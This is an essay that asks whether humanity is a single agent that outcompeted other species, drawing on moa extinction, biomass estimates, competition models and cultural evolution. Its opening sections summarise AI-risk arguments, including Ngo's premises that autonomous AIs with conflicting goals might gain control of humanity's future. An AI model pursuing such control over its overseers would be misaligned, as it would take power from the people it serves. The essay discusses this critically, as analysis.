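# Is humanity a single agent that won the contest for the world? The criteria for calling a group an agent

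## The claim that humanity is one agent that won

People often say that humans outcompeted the other species and now control the planet, which suggests a contest with a single winner. "Humans" here covers roughly eight billion living people and everyone who came before them, most of whom never met and many of whom fought each other. Whether such a group can act as a single agent is a question in the theory of agency, the branch of philosophy that asks what a thing must be like to have goals and act on them. Decision theorists, biologists and researchers on causal models study the same question with their own methods, and their answers about groups do not always match.

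### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

Writers on artificial intelligence have made the claim more prominent by using it as a premise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave it a much-quoted form in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them (passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*). Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" once machines are much more intelligent than they are. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues more briefly that intelligence gives "us" power over other species, that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that people therefore face the problem of keeping power over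 things more powerful than themselves.

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls his version the "second species" argument and notes that Russell's gorilla problem is the same idea. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do the whole range of human cognitive work.) Human intelligence, Ngo argues, lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and thereby control the world more than any other species does. If AIs become better at those tasks and do not want to obey, humanity might drop to second place. He defends four premises, each as something with a significant chance of coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

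1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

None of the four mentions animals, which serve instead as evidence that intelligence brings control. Ngo writes in his conclusion that the main reason to expect AGI to be a major event is what human history shows about the importance of intelligence. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page by Katja Grace and others, argues that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get their way because they are more cognitively capable. Critics dispute both that explanation and the analogy with AI.

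The wording of these arguments matters for the theory of agency because it treats a species as one party facing another. The AI Impacts page quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom asking in 2015 why the chimpanzees have not flicked humanity's off switch, and answering that "we are an intelligent adversary" who can anticipate threats and plan around them. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting conflict when two species "both want the same thing and only one can have it". Campanella (2024), writing for Project Syndicate, describes bigger brains as "leading to effective world domination" by humans. Ngo credits human success partly to "our relentless drive to survive and thrive", which sounds like a single drive belonging to a single agent.

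Probably none of these writers would defend the view that humanity has a mind. They are using a common shorthand. But the argument partly depends on that shorthand, since a warning that humanity may lose control of its future makes most sense if humanity has that control now.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Humans outcompeted the other species and now control the planet" packs together at least three claims:

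- The dominance claim: humans dominate other species. Dominance here means the power of one species to decide, by intention or as a side effect, what happens to others.
- The contest claim: humans dominate because they won a competition.
- The single-agent claim: the winner of that competition is one agent.

Any of these could be true while another is false. Grey squirrels have displaced red squirrels across most of England, partly by outcompeting them for food, but nobody thinks grey squirrels are one agent. A species could come to dominate without winning a contest if a change in climate killed its rivals and it spread into the space they left. A parish council may well be an agent, though it dominates very little. Even Russell's gorilla story describes no contest. One lineage branches off from another by accident, and much later its members control the other's fate.

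It is easy to assume that humanity is a single agent when claiming that it dominates the world. Russell defines power, within the standard approach to AI, as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. This works well for a chess program or a person, but applying it to a whole species presupposes that the species has objectives, which is the point in dispute. One can avoid this by applying the definition to individual people. A farmer who wants a field, for example, gets it whatever the animals living there want. Defining dominance to include side effects also avoids the problem, because nobody has to intend a side effect.

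Butterick's *Domination*, an essay on AI risk, separates dominance from agency in machines. A future system might dominate people with no concern for them, much as a tornado destroys houses. The essay also extends Russell's story back through evolution, where one successful species after another has gained dominion over those it came from. If that is right, dominance existed before any species could plausibly be said to act on a plan.

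### Agents, group agents and crowds

This report uses "agent" to mean a system that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on the two together. For example, a woman is an agent if she leaves for the shop at half past five because she wants bread and believes the shop shuts at six. Russell's textbook definition is looser: an entity that perceives and acts. He applies it to humans, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. By that definition, calling humanity an agent would tell us almost nothing. The stricter definition also has borderline cases, since a thermostat registers the temperature and has a setting, so what counts as an agent depends largely on how rich the representations and goals have to be.

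A group agent is a group that is itself an agent, with beliefs or goals that one cannot determine just by examining each member. A company, the usual candidate, can follow a plan for decades while every director who voted for it retires, and few of its employees may hold its official view of a market.

A non-agentive group consists of agents but is not itself an agent. The people on a beach on a hot afternoon each have beliefs and plans. They fill the car park, leave litter and go home at dusk, so an observer could describe the crowd's behaviour quite accurately, but the crowd has no goal of its own. If a child goes missing and the same people link arms to search the shallows, they come much closer to being a group agent for half an hour.

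A group's size and power do not determine whether it is an agent, and neither does the presence of group agents inside it. Many of the states, firms and churches within humanity are good candidates for agency, but humanity as a whole may still not be an agent, just as the people on a beach may be only a crowd even if they include three football teams.

### Who exterminated the moa?

A sentence with a plural subject is often ambiguous. "Humans did X" can mean that each or many humans did X separately (the distributive reading) or that humanity did X as one (the collective reading). The extinction of New Zealand's moa shows how much the two readings can differ.

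Moa were flightless birds. There were nine species, the smallest the size of a turkey and the largest much bigger than an ostrich. Polynesian settlers, the ancestors of the Māori, reached New Zealand around 1280. *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* (Wehi, Cox and colleagues, 2018) reports estimates that the founders probably numbered fewer than 400. *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (Holdaway, Allentoft and colleagues, 2014) calculates that the country's population was still no more than 2,000 when moa disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island, less than 150 years after settlement began.

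This small population wiped out the moa without killing them in large numbers. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues (2025), in *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence of human arrival?*, simulated six moa species and checked the results against the fossil record. They estimate that people took only 4 to 6 per cent of the birds and 2.5 to 12 per cent of the eggs each year. Moa matured late and laid few eggs, so they could not replace even these losses. The NZ Herald, reporting on the study before peer review, said extinction took 95 to 315 years, depending on the species.

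Suppose, for illustration, that hunting shrank a bird population by 3 per cent each year. A population of 100 would fall to 97 in the first year, a drop that bad weather could easily explain. After a century, fewer than five birds would be left.

"Killed moa" is therefore true of many individual hunters, but "exterminated the moa" is true of none of them. This doesn't imply that humanity, or at least the human population of New Zealand, exterminated the moa as a single agent. Walkers can wear away a dune without any one of them noticeably damaging it, and without acting as a single agent. On the distributive reading, the extinction is just the sum of many separate killings over several generations.

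For the collective reading to hold, some body spanning both main islands would also have had to know how the moa were doing, prefer one outcome to another, and be able to make hunters comply. Tomlinson told the NZ Herald that detecting the decline might have been "impossible" even with modern conservation methods. Making hunters comply would have been harder still. In the simulations, moa survive only if people leave at least half the country's land unhunted and take just 1 per cent of the birds a year. In the University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand's iconic moa* (2025), Tomlinson calls no-take zones on that scale extremely difficult to implement, given the settlers' social structures and their reliance on wild food.

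The pattern of settlement also suggests many local groups. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* (2024) models people spreading quickly across the North Island from the north-west, and more slowly across the South Island from the east coast. The Conversation's *How did early Māori society develop?* (2026) describes a site at Waihemo, on that east coast, that people used repeatedly between 1320 and 1440. By about 1410 they had turned from moa and seals towards shellfish, fish, dogs and open-country birds. We would expect this shift if people in each camp ate what they could find and adjusted as moa grew scarce.

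Wehi and colleagues studied *whakataukī*, the ancestral sayings of Māori oral tradition, for evidence that people noticed the extinction of the moa. Around 30 of the 657 sayings about animals concern moa, and their language of loss suggests that people widely noted and discussed the extinction. Moa probably ceased to matter ecologically around 1400–1450, but among the animal sayings as a whole, statements about causes become common only in those that the researchers date to 1500–1800. None of the animal sayings sets out a management practice.

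This evidence is indirect. The dates rest on one expert's judgement of the language (he assigned 81 per cent of test sentences to the correct one of two periods), and a saying of about eight words has little room for hunting rules. Māori communities were capable of making such rules, and harvests of the sooty shearwater, a seabird, have run for several centuries under practices that each generation taught the next, with chiefs largely responsible for managing them. So smaller groups could make decisions about hunting birds. But there is no sign that anyone decided for all the moa hunters at once, and perhaps nobody ever decided to drive moa extinct.

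The contest claim looks odd here as well. People and moa were not rivals for a prize. The people ate the moa.

### What depends on the answer

Whether humanity is an agent matters most obviously for blame. According to the NZ Herald, the moa study was not about assigning blame to the first settlers. On the distributive reading there is little to assign, because each hunter is responsible for only a few birds, killed for food, and could not see the total. The total harm can then be far greater than any one person's share of the fault. If humanity is an agent, it can be guilty too, even where every member has a decent excuse.

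Bargaining is a stricter criterion, because it needs someone who can accept terms and hold members to them. If gorillas could negotiate, they might reach an agreement with a government or a logging company. The agreement would have some value, but people outside it could go on clearing forest. Altman's picture of two species in conflict over one prize leaves out this difficulty, which anyone trying to make peace with either side would face.

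If humanity has a goal, such as Ngo's drive to survive and thrive, an observer should also be able to predict what it will do by asking what serves that goal. This method does badly at predicting the moa's extinction. A single agent that lived on moa and cared about feeding its grandchildren would have had reason to hunt less. An observer who considered separate households, each hungry that winter, would have predicted the extinction much better.

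Finally, people use humanity as a precedent for AI. Ngo grants that the evolution of human intelligence and the development of AI are not fully analogous, but calls humans the best example available for thinking about generally intelligent AIs. If humanity took over the world as one agent pursuing its goals, that is some evidence about what another powerful agent would do. But if a great many agents took it over without any of them aiming to, the example shows what uncoordinated groups do to bystanders and bears less directly on a single powerful mind.

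### Five kinds of criterion

Philosophers and scientists have proposed roughly five kinds of criteria for telling a group agent from a crowd. A group can meet some of them and fail others. An ant colony, for example, has very little internal conflict, but ants don't make promises to one another.

- On the criterion of own judgments, a group is an agent if it has a procedure, such as voting, that yields judgments of the group which can differ from those of most members.
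- On the criterion of commitment, what makes the group one is that its members have committed themselves together to some aim, in a way that none of them can cancel alone.
- On the criterion of coherent preferences, the group's choices must be free of cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) and similar faults, so that one utility function, a numerical scoring of outcomes, can represent them.
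- On the criterion of prediction, a group counts as an agent to the extent that ascribing a single goal to it correctly predicts what it does, including how it would respond if circumstances changed.
- On the criterion of absence of internal competition, which comes from biology, the members must have so nearly stopped competing with each other that the group functions as one organism.

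## What human dominance consists of

Species can be ranked by their total weight, the energy they use, what they build or how many other species they wipe out. Humans lead on some of these measures and rank far from the top on others. None of them measures dominance directly, because a species can have a large total weight or population without having much power over other species.

### Weighing the living world

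Ecologists often start with biomass, the total mass of a group's living members, because counting individuals would treat a bacterium and a whale as equals. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, used hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass of every kingdom of life. They measured it in carbon so that differences in organisms' water content wouldn't distort the comparison. For a typical group, they started from local samples, related the densities in them to something mapped worldwide, such as temperature, and used that relation to estimate densities in unsampled places.

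Independent methods often gave different totals, so the researchers usually took the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n estimates. For wild birds, one method gave 24 million tonnes of live weight and another gave 5 million, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The final estimate was the square root of 24 × 5, or about 11 million tonnes. An ordinary average would have been 14.5 million, because a single high figure raises it more.

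Bar-On and his co-authors express uncertainty as a factor by which the estimate can be multiplied or divided. They estimate that fungi contain 12 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon, with a factor of 3, so the true figure is probably between 4 and 36. The table below gives their figures, plus one for ants from *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022), which combines 489 local studies.

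| Group | Biomass (gigatonnes of carbon) | Uncertainty | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | factor of 1.2 | 7,500 times |
| Bacteria | 70 | factor of 10 | about 1,200 times |
| Fungi | 12 | factor of 3 | 200 times |
| All animals | 2 | factor of 5 | about 33 times |
| Livestock | 0.1 | – | 1.7 times |
| Humans | 0.06 | – | 1 |
| Antarctic krill (one species) | 0.05 | – | 0.8 times |
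| Ants | 0.012 | ± 0.003 | 0.2 times |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | – | 0.1 times |

Plants are by far the heaviest group of organisms, and *The Woody Planet* attributes about 60 per cent of all biomass to trees alone. Humans make up about one part in 9,000. Better data won't bring humans near the top, because even if bacteria weigh only a tenth of the best estimate, they still outweigh humans more than a hundred times.

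The ranking also depends on how species are grouped. Ants include more than 15,700 named species and subspecies, yet together they weigh only about a fifth as much as humans, despite an often-repeated claim that the two weigh the same. The estimate leaves out underground ants, so the true figure is probably higher. Antarctic krill, a single species, weigh nearly as much as humans.

Humans rank much higher by weight among mammals, though still second to cattle. In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) put cattle at about 420 million tonnes of live weight and humans at 390 million. All wild land mammals together weigh 22 million tonnes, about as much as the world's dogs, and wild sea mammals weigh 39 million. The wild figures are the least certain. Only 392 land species, about 6 per cent of the total, had global population counts, although those species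 made up more than half the weight. For another 4,413 species, the researchers used a model that predicts population density from traits such as body mass and range. The 95 per cent interval for wild land mammals is 13 to 38 million tonnes.

Santini and colleagues think the figure is too low. They used local density measurements to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, objected that about 85 per cent of this came from ten species, and that the method implies populations far above what most specialists accept. Even by Santini's estimate, humans would still weigh seven times as much as those 158 species, although a full count by the same method would narrow the gap.

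A further census by Greenspoon's group goes back to 1850. Since then, the total mass of wild mammals on land and at sea has fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while that of humans and domesticated animals has grown to about 1,100 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). The early figures for wild animals are rough, and Nature Asia reports the fall more cautiously as "more than half".

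Comparisons with the world before humans are even rougher. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total weight of wild land mammals has fallen to about a seventh of its earlier level, while the weight of all mammals, including humans and livestock, has grown about fourfold. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for largely ignoring how uncertain the estimate of the earlier weight is. If large herbivores were more common than that estimate implies, wild mammals have declined even more steeply, but the weight of all mammals has grown less than fourfold.

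### Energy, movement, buildings and extinctions

Biomass is a poor measure of how much one species harms another, and the share of plant growth a species uses is a better one, because almost every animal depends on that growth. To stay alive, plants burn part of what they make, and the rest is called net primary production. Ecologists calculate how much of it humans appropriate by adding what people harvest or burn to the growth lost where people have converted land to other uses. They estimate the total at around a quarter of the growth that the world's land could support.

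"Appropriate" is slightly misleading, because the figure includes all the plant growth lost when a car park replaces woodland, even though people harvest nothing from the car park. The figure is therefore a better measure of what other species lose than of what humans gain. It also covers only land. The sea produces about as much plant growth as the land, and people harvest very little of it directly, so the share for the whole planet is closer to an eighth.

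Humanity stands out more in its energy use. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 0.8 terawatts (trillion watts). Including fuel and electricity, humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, or 25 times as much as its bodies need. No other animal comes close to this ratio. The Weizmann Institute of Science reports that a single airline burns as much energy as all wild birds combined.

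Even so, the new growth of plants and algae stores well over 100 terawatts. Plants will always rank highest on a measure of energy flow through living bodies, since only about 10 per cent of the energy at one level of a food chain typically reaches the next. *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* traces this rule of thumb to the ecologist Lindeman. Humans have partly escaped this limit by burning the remains of organisms that died millions of years ago.

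*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025), a study led by Yuval Rosenberg, multiplied each group's biomass by the distance it travels in a year. The human total was about 40 times that of all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined, and human walking alone was six times that of these animals. The estimate for wild land animals could be wrong by a factor of three, but the human total would still be about 13 times as large.

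Greenspoon and colleagues cite a finding that human-made objects now have more mass than all living things. Life's 550 gigatonnes of carbon correspond to about 1,100 gigatonnes of dry matter, so there must be around 140 tonnes of materials such as concrete, brick and metal for every living person. The comparison leaves out the water in living things. It also leaves out what other species produce, such as the chalk and limestone that marine organisms have laid down over hundreds of millions of years, which would far outweigh all cities combined.

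Extinctions show human power over other species most plainly. Ritchie (2021) counts more than 178 large mammal species lost in the Quaternary megafauna extinction, which ran from roughly 50,000 to 3,000 years ago, including about half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms. Bar-On and his co-authors say only that human activity "contributed" to it. The climate was also changing, and researchers disagree about how much each cause mattered. It seems unlikely that any other animal species has eliminated so many large ones.

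### Does evolution have a winner?

People on online forums about AI have argued over whether humans are evolution's winner, partly because some of them use human evolution as a precedent for how trained AI systems might turn out. The argument began when someone pointed out that different ways of weighting species give different winners. If individuals count equally, the winner may be *Pelagibacter*, a marine bacterium with roughly 10²⁸ living cells. Weighting by mass favours trees, and weighting by energy flow favours algae and grasses. The person suspected that some weighting would put humans first but hadn't found one.

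Others proposed measuring dominance by the energy a species controls, including the energy from its engines and power stations. This measure ranks humans first, and it fits the intuition that people, who can burn down a forest, have a power over trees that trees don't have over people. But plants and bacteria can hardly be said to control anything. If only agents can be ranked, an agent will always come first, so the ranking can't be evidence that agency is what wins.

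A different defence is to compare humans with their relatives. There are eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so humans are more than 10,000 times as numerous, even though both descend from the same ancestors. One can also compare humans with their own ancestors of 200,000 years ago and say that the human way of life is winning because it has spread so much since then.

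The most serious objection is that natural selection favours genes and traits that help their bearers reproduce in a particular environment, rather than species as a whole (whether it also acts between groups is a separate dispute). One participant gave the example of sharks that eat their siblings in the womb. The first shark to do so left more descendants, but the habit may well have made the species rarer. The size of a species' population therefore doesn't show how well any of its members did under natural selection.

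This objection is right about evolution, but it doesn't refute the claim that humans are dominant. Whether gorillas survive depends largely on what humans do, no matter how we measure reproductive success. It's better to ask which species have power over which others, and how they got it, than to look for an evolutionary champion.

### What competition means in ecology

The contest claim says that humans came by their power through competition. In ecology two species compete when each reduces the other's growth, usually by using something that both need. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, working separately in the 1920s, developed the standard model. For two species with populations N₁ and N₂, it consists of two equations:

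dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (K₁ − N₁ − a₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (K₂ − N₂ − a₂₁N₁) / K₂

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the populations change. Each r is how fast a species grows when it has plenty of room. Each K is a carrying capacity, the largest population the habitat can support when the other species is absent. a₁₂ is how much one member of species 2 holds back species 1, compared with one extra member of species 1, and a₂₁ is the corresponding effect of species 1 on species 2.

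Species 1 excludes species 2 if a few members of species 1 can multiply in a habitat already full of species 2 (K₁ > a₁₂K₂), but a few members of species 2 cannot multiply in a habitat already full of species 1 (K₂ < a₂₁K₁).

Suppose K₁ = 1000, K₂ = 400, a₁₂ = 0.5 and a₂₁ = 1. A full population of species 2 uses up only 0.5 × 400 = 200 of the 1000 places open to species 1, so species 1 can always get in. A full population of species 1 uses up 1 × 1000 = 1000 places, but only 400 are open to species 2. Species 2 therefore dies out, and species 1 settles at 1000.

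Now change a₂₁ to 0.3, perhaps because species 2 has started eating something that species 1 leaves alone. A full population of species 1 now takes up 300 of species 2's 400 places, so species 2 can grow from small numbers too, and the two coexist. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the populations at which they settle:

N₁ = (K₁ − a₁₂K₂) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁) = 800 / 0.85 ≈ 941

N₂ = (K₂ − a₂₁K₁) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁) = 100 / 0.85 ≈ 118

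The two cases differ in only one number, which determines whether a species survives. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in the condition, so breeding faster doesn't guarantee winning. The model also has no term for what either species wants, and it works equally well for yeasts in a flask. Even if humans had outcompeted every other animal on Earth in this sense, it wouldn't follow that humanity had tried to, or that it was capable of trying.

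The model also fits human history rather badly, because it holds each carrying capacity fixed. Our World in Data estimates that all land mammals, including humans and livestock, weighed about 250 million tonnes in 1850, while all mammals today weigh roughly 1,100 million. People used knowledge passed on by earlier generations to increase the number of humans and livestock the land could support, through fertiliser, better crops and fossil fuel, rather than simply replacing wild animals one for one.

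### Hunting, herding and side effects

Some human effects on other species are competition in the ecologist's sense. Cattle and wild grazers eat the same grass, and when a rancher fences off a plain, the wild herds have less of it. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* reports that livestock production occupies over a quarter of the world's land surface, so this kind of competition is widespread. The cattle eat the grass that the wild herds lose, so the winning side is already a partnership of two species, humans and cattle.

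Much of the rest is predation, in which one species gains by eating the other, as humans did with moa and whales. The total mass of sea mammals has fallen from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million, mainly because of industrial hunting in the mid-twentieth century. The whalers were hunting whales, not competing with them for krill. A predator that depends on one kind of prey usually declines along with it, which gives the prey a chance to recover. Humans can hunt an animal until it is nearly gone and then eat something else, as the moa hunters at Waihemo did.

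People cause other losses without gaining anything from them. Ships carry rats to islands where birds nest on the ground, and exhaust gases warm the sea over a coral reef. Ecologists call such one-sided harm amensalism. Side effects can also benefit other species. White-tailed deer now have the greatest total weight of any wild land mammal species. Their numbers in North America have recovered to about what they were before European colonization, and Greenspoon and his colleagues think the decline of wolves probably helped deer in general.

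One species can suffer in several of these ways at once, so "outcompeted" is a poor summary. The word suggests that humans and the losing species wanted the same thing and humans got it. That fairly describes ranchers and bison, but not whalers and whales, and it makes even less sense for a ship's crew and a seabird they have never seen.

### Did wheat, cattle and rats win too?

If success means numbers or total weight, other species have succeeded alongside humans. Cattle outweigh people, and poultry outweigh all wild birds, although the margin depends heavily on the estimate used for wild birds. Wheat began as a few wild grasses in the Middle East and now covers around 220 million hectares, about nine times the area of the United Kingdom. Being useful to humans has been a very effective way for these species to spread their genes, though they never chose it as a strategy.

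Cattle do not seem to dominate the world, because people decide how many there are, which of them breed and when they die. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, died out in Poland in 1627. Humans largely determined both that extinction and the success of domestic cattle. Cattle also depend on people more than people depend on them. If people stopped eating beef and drinking milk, the number of cattle would fall to a small fraction of what it is now, whereas people could live without cattle, with some trouble.

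Wheat is a harder case because billions of people rely on it, and a disease that destroyed the crop could cause famine on several continents. In that sense wheat has considerable power over what happens to humans, but only as a side effect, and it has no way to use that power. It can't, for example, withhold grain to stop farmers from switching to barley when wheat prices fall.

The success of rats shows a limit to human dominance. Human settlement unintentionally gave them stored grain to eat and sewers to live in, and people have spent centuries trying to poison them without getting rid of them. Black rats, brown rats and house mice live so closely with people that Greenspoon and his colleagues left them out of their count of wild mammals.

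### The microbes that changed the atmosphere

Someone might accept all this and still see the scale of human influence as evidence that humanity is an agent and not just a crowd. Humans have roughly halved the world's plant biomass and are changing its climate.

Cyanobacteria are the best counterexample. These microbes use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. Around 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere, which had held almost none. It was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. It also reacted with methane, a greenhouse gas, and may have helped bring on a severe ice age. Microbes leave so few fossils that nobody can count the extinctions, but the oxygen changed the planet at least as much as anything humans have done, and nearly all animals now depend on it.

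Neither individual cyanobacteria nor cyanobacteria as a group represented the state of the atmosphere. Each cell released oxygen because of its chemistry. A system that aimed at a certain level of oxygen would have cut back when there was too much, but cyanobacteria would have kept adding more until it killed them.

Since dominance includes side effects, cyanobacteria had plenty of it. They determined the fate of countless other organisms without having a goal, so the size of humanity's effects doesn't show whether humanity is an agent. Unlike cyanobacteria, some humans have measured what they are doing to the atmosphere and are trying to stop it. Whether that makes the whole group an agent depends on what those people can get everyone else to do.

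### What humans have won

Humans dominate other large animals. On most of the world's usable land, people choose what grows, and any big wild mammal there survives because people protect it, tolerate it or have not yet removed it. No other species has such deliberate power over so many others at once. Humans have this power even though their total mass is less than that of cattle and far less than that of trees.

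But there was no single contest with an agreed prize, and competition between species has not ended. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and its numbers have been large for only the last few thousand years. Cyanobacteria have existed for more than two billion years and still produce oxygen. Bacteria kill millions of people every year, and humans could not survive without the many kinds that live in soil and in their guts. A species can also lose its power, as humans would if a nuclear war or a bad enough pandemic left a few scattered survivors with very little control over anything.

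We also can't tell from any of these measurements who did the dominating. The world holds 420 million tonnes of cattle because many people, over thousands of years, wanted milk, leather, beef or something to pull a plough, without anyone choosing the total.

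## How humans came to dominate, and what did the winning

For most of its 300,000 years, our species seems to have had little more power over other animals than lions or wolves do. People 100,000 years ago already had brains about as large as ours, so having a human brain can't have been enough. Writers have named four different winners: clever individuals, a shared stock of culture, the species as a whole, and the small part of the species that owned the right machines.

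### Clever individuals

Ngo and AI Impacts credit human dominance largely to intelligence. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay, objects that this explanation generalizes from one case. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards kill them, and the cleverest animal in a forest doesn't usually control it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes the same point with elephants, which are cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. Ravens also control very little, although *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that they do about as well as great apes on a broad set of tests.

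Cleverness doesn't guarantee victory even in a contest between two parties. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel will beat a rational opponent, who can see that swerving is now the only way to survive. One reply to the online essay argues from this case that a stupid player can beat a smart one by giving up options.

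The essay suggests that humans crossed some threshold that no other animal has reached. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues looked for such differences in 2007, in an experiment that the raven researchers later used as a model for their own. Herrmann's team gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or picking a tool that would work. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a way of opening a tube.

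On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both averaged 68 per cent correct and orang-utans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74 per cent, while both ape species scored between 33 and 36 per cent. After watching someone get a treat out of a tube, the children copied the demonstration, while the apes tended to bite the tube or try to break it.

Herrmann's team concluded that humans start out with unusual skill at learning from other people and use it to acquire other mental abilities, rather than starting out with more of every ability. An obvious weakness of the experiment is that the demonstrators were human, so only the children were learning from their own species. Chimpanzees also have more social understanding than researchers once believed. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes studies in which chimpanzees look towards the place where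 a person wrongly believes an object to be. The gap in social learning is probably real, but its size in this experiment may be partly due to the use of human demonstrators.

Adult humans do far better on physical problems than any two-year-old. It is hard to determine how much of that comes from a better brain and how much from twenty years of instruction, because nobody can ethically raise a child without instruction. Grace addresses the question with a thought experiment. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is less intelligent than Alice but has far more power. Today's geniuses also don't live very differently from their neighbours. The intelligence of Alice and of everyone who lived between her and Bob produced much of what Bob enjoys.

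### How culture accumulates without a designer

Bob's advantage is cumulative culture, the anthropologists' term for knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich developed much of the theory. They argue that culture can produce solutions that none of their users understand.

Henrich's best example, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is manioc, a root crop whose bitter varieties release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a sceptical cook who dropped the other steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong. Her family would develop chronic cyanide poisoning years later, when she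 would have little reason to suspect the manioc. The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian technique, and cyanide poisoning remains a health problem in parts of Africa.

Probably nobody worked the procedure out from scratch. It could have developed in roughly this way:

1. Cooks vary what they do, through carelessness, curiosity or a shortage of firewood.
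2. Some variations happen to make a household healthier, though nobody knows why.
3. Healthier households raise more children, who cook as their mothers did, and neighbours copy people who seem to be doing well.
4. Learners copy the whole routine, including the steps that look pointless.
5. The next generation starts from the improved routine, and its own accidents build on it.

Faithful copying explains much of humans' success, because a learner who kept only the steps that made sense to her would discard useful ones. Apes that skip steps to go straight for a treat are behaving reasonably, but they would never have learned to process bitter manioc that way.

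Culture also changed human bodies. Once people cooked and ground their food, they could manage with smaller guts and feed larger brains, and larger brains could hold more culture. Human brains have roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* describes two leading explanations of this growth, and in both, other people were the most important part of a person's surroundings. One is that people needed bigger brains to outwit each other, and the other is that they needed them to learn from each other.

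The history of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland shows how little individual intelligence can do when people lose those they would have learned from. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the group's older members, and the survivors did not know how to make kayaks, bows or the spears they had used for fishing. They were as clever as their parents, had seen these things in use, and badly needed them. Yet they did without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again.

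If culture won the contest, it is an odd winner, because its parts, such as a library or a technique for processing manioc, have no goals. People have goals when they cook or build a boat, but they seldom aim to build up the culture that will make their great-grandchildren powerful. Some later additions to that culture were deliberate. The United States government planned the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed about a hundred thousand people for several years. Grace remarks that it took this much work even with John von Neumann, one of the century's cleverest mathematicians. But nobody planned the centuries of mathematics, metalworking and bookkeeping that the project needed.

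### Does a bigger population keep more?

Henrich proposed in 2004 that the number of people who learn from each other helps determine how much culture they can keep. In his model, everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the old one. Copying is imperfect, so most learners do worse than their model, but a few do better through luck or talent. Let α be how far a typical learner falls short, and β how widely learners vary. With N learners, the expected change in skill from one generation to the next is:

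change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The 0.577 is a constant that comes from the particular distribution of learners' skill that Henrich assumed. Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which gives a critical population:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is seven times β, the group needs about 600 learners to keep the skill. For a harder skill, where α is eight times β, it needs about 1,700. A group of 1,000 could keep the easier skill but would slowly lose the harder one, even if its members were as able as people elsewhere. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania apparently lost some of their technology after rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago.

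Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). For ten island societies around the time of early European contact, they counted the kinds of tool each used to get food from the sea and the parts in each tool. The journalist Matt Ridley cites a stick for prying clams off a reef, which had one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which had sixteen. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71.

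Hawaii thus had 250 times the people and about five and a half times the kinds of tool. We would expect such a weak effect if it depends on the logarithm of population, as in Henrich's equation. But Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people, had 43 kinds of tool, while the Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000, had only 19. The sample is also small, at ten cases, and one has a far larger population than the rest. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, analysed data on Oceania, Tasmania and the Arctic and reached the opposite conclusion.

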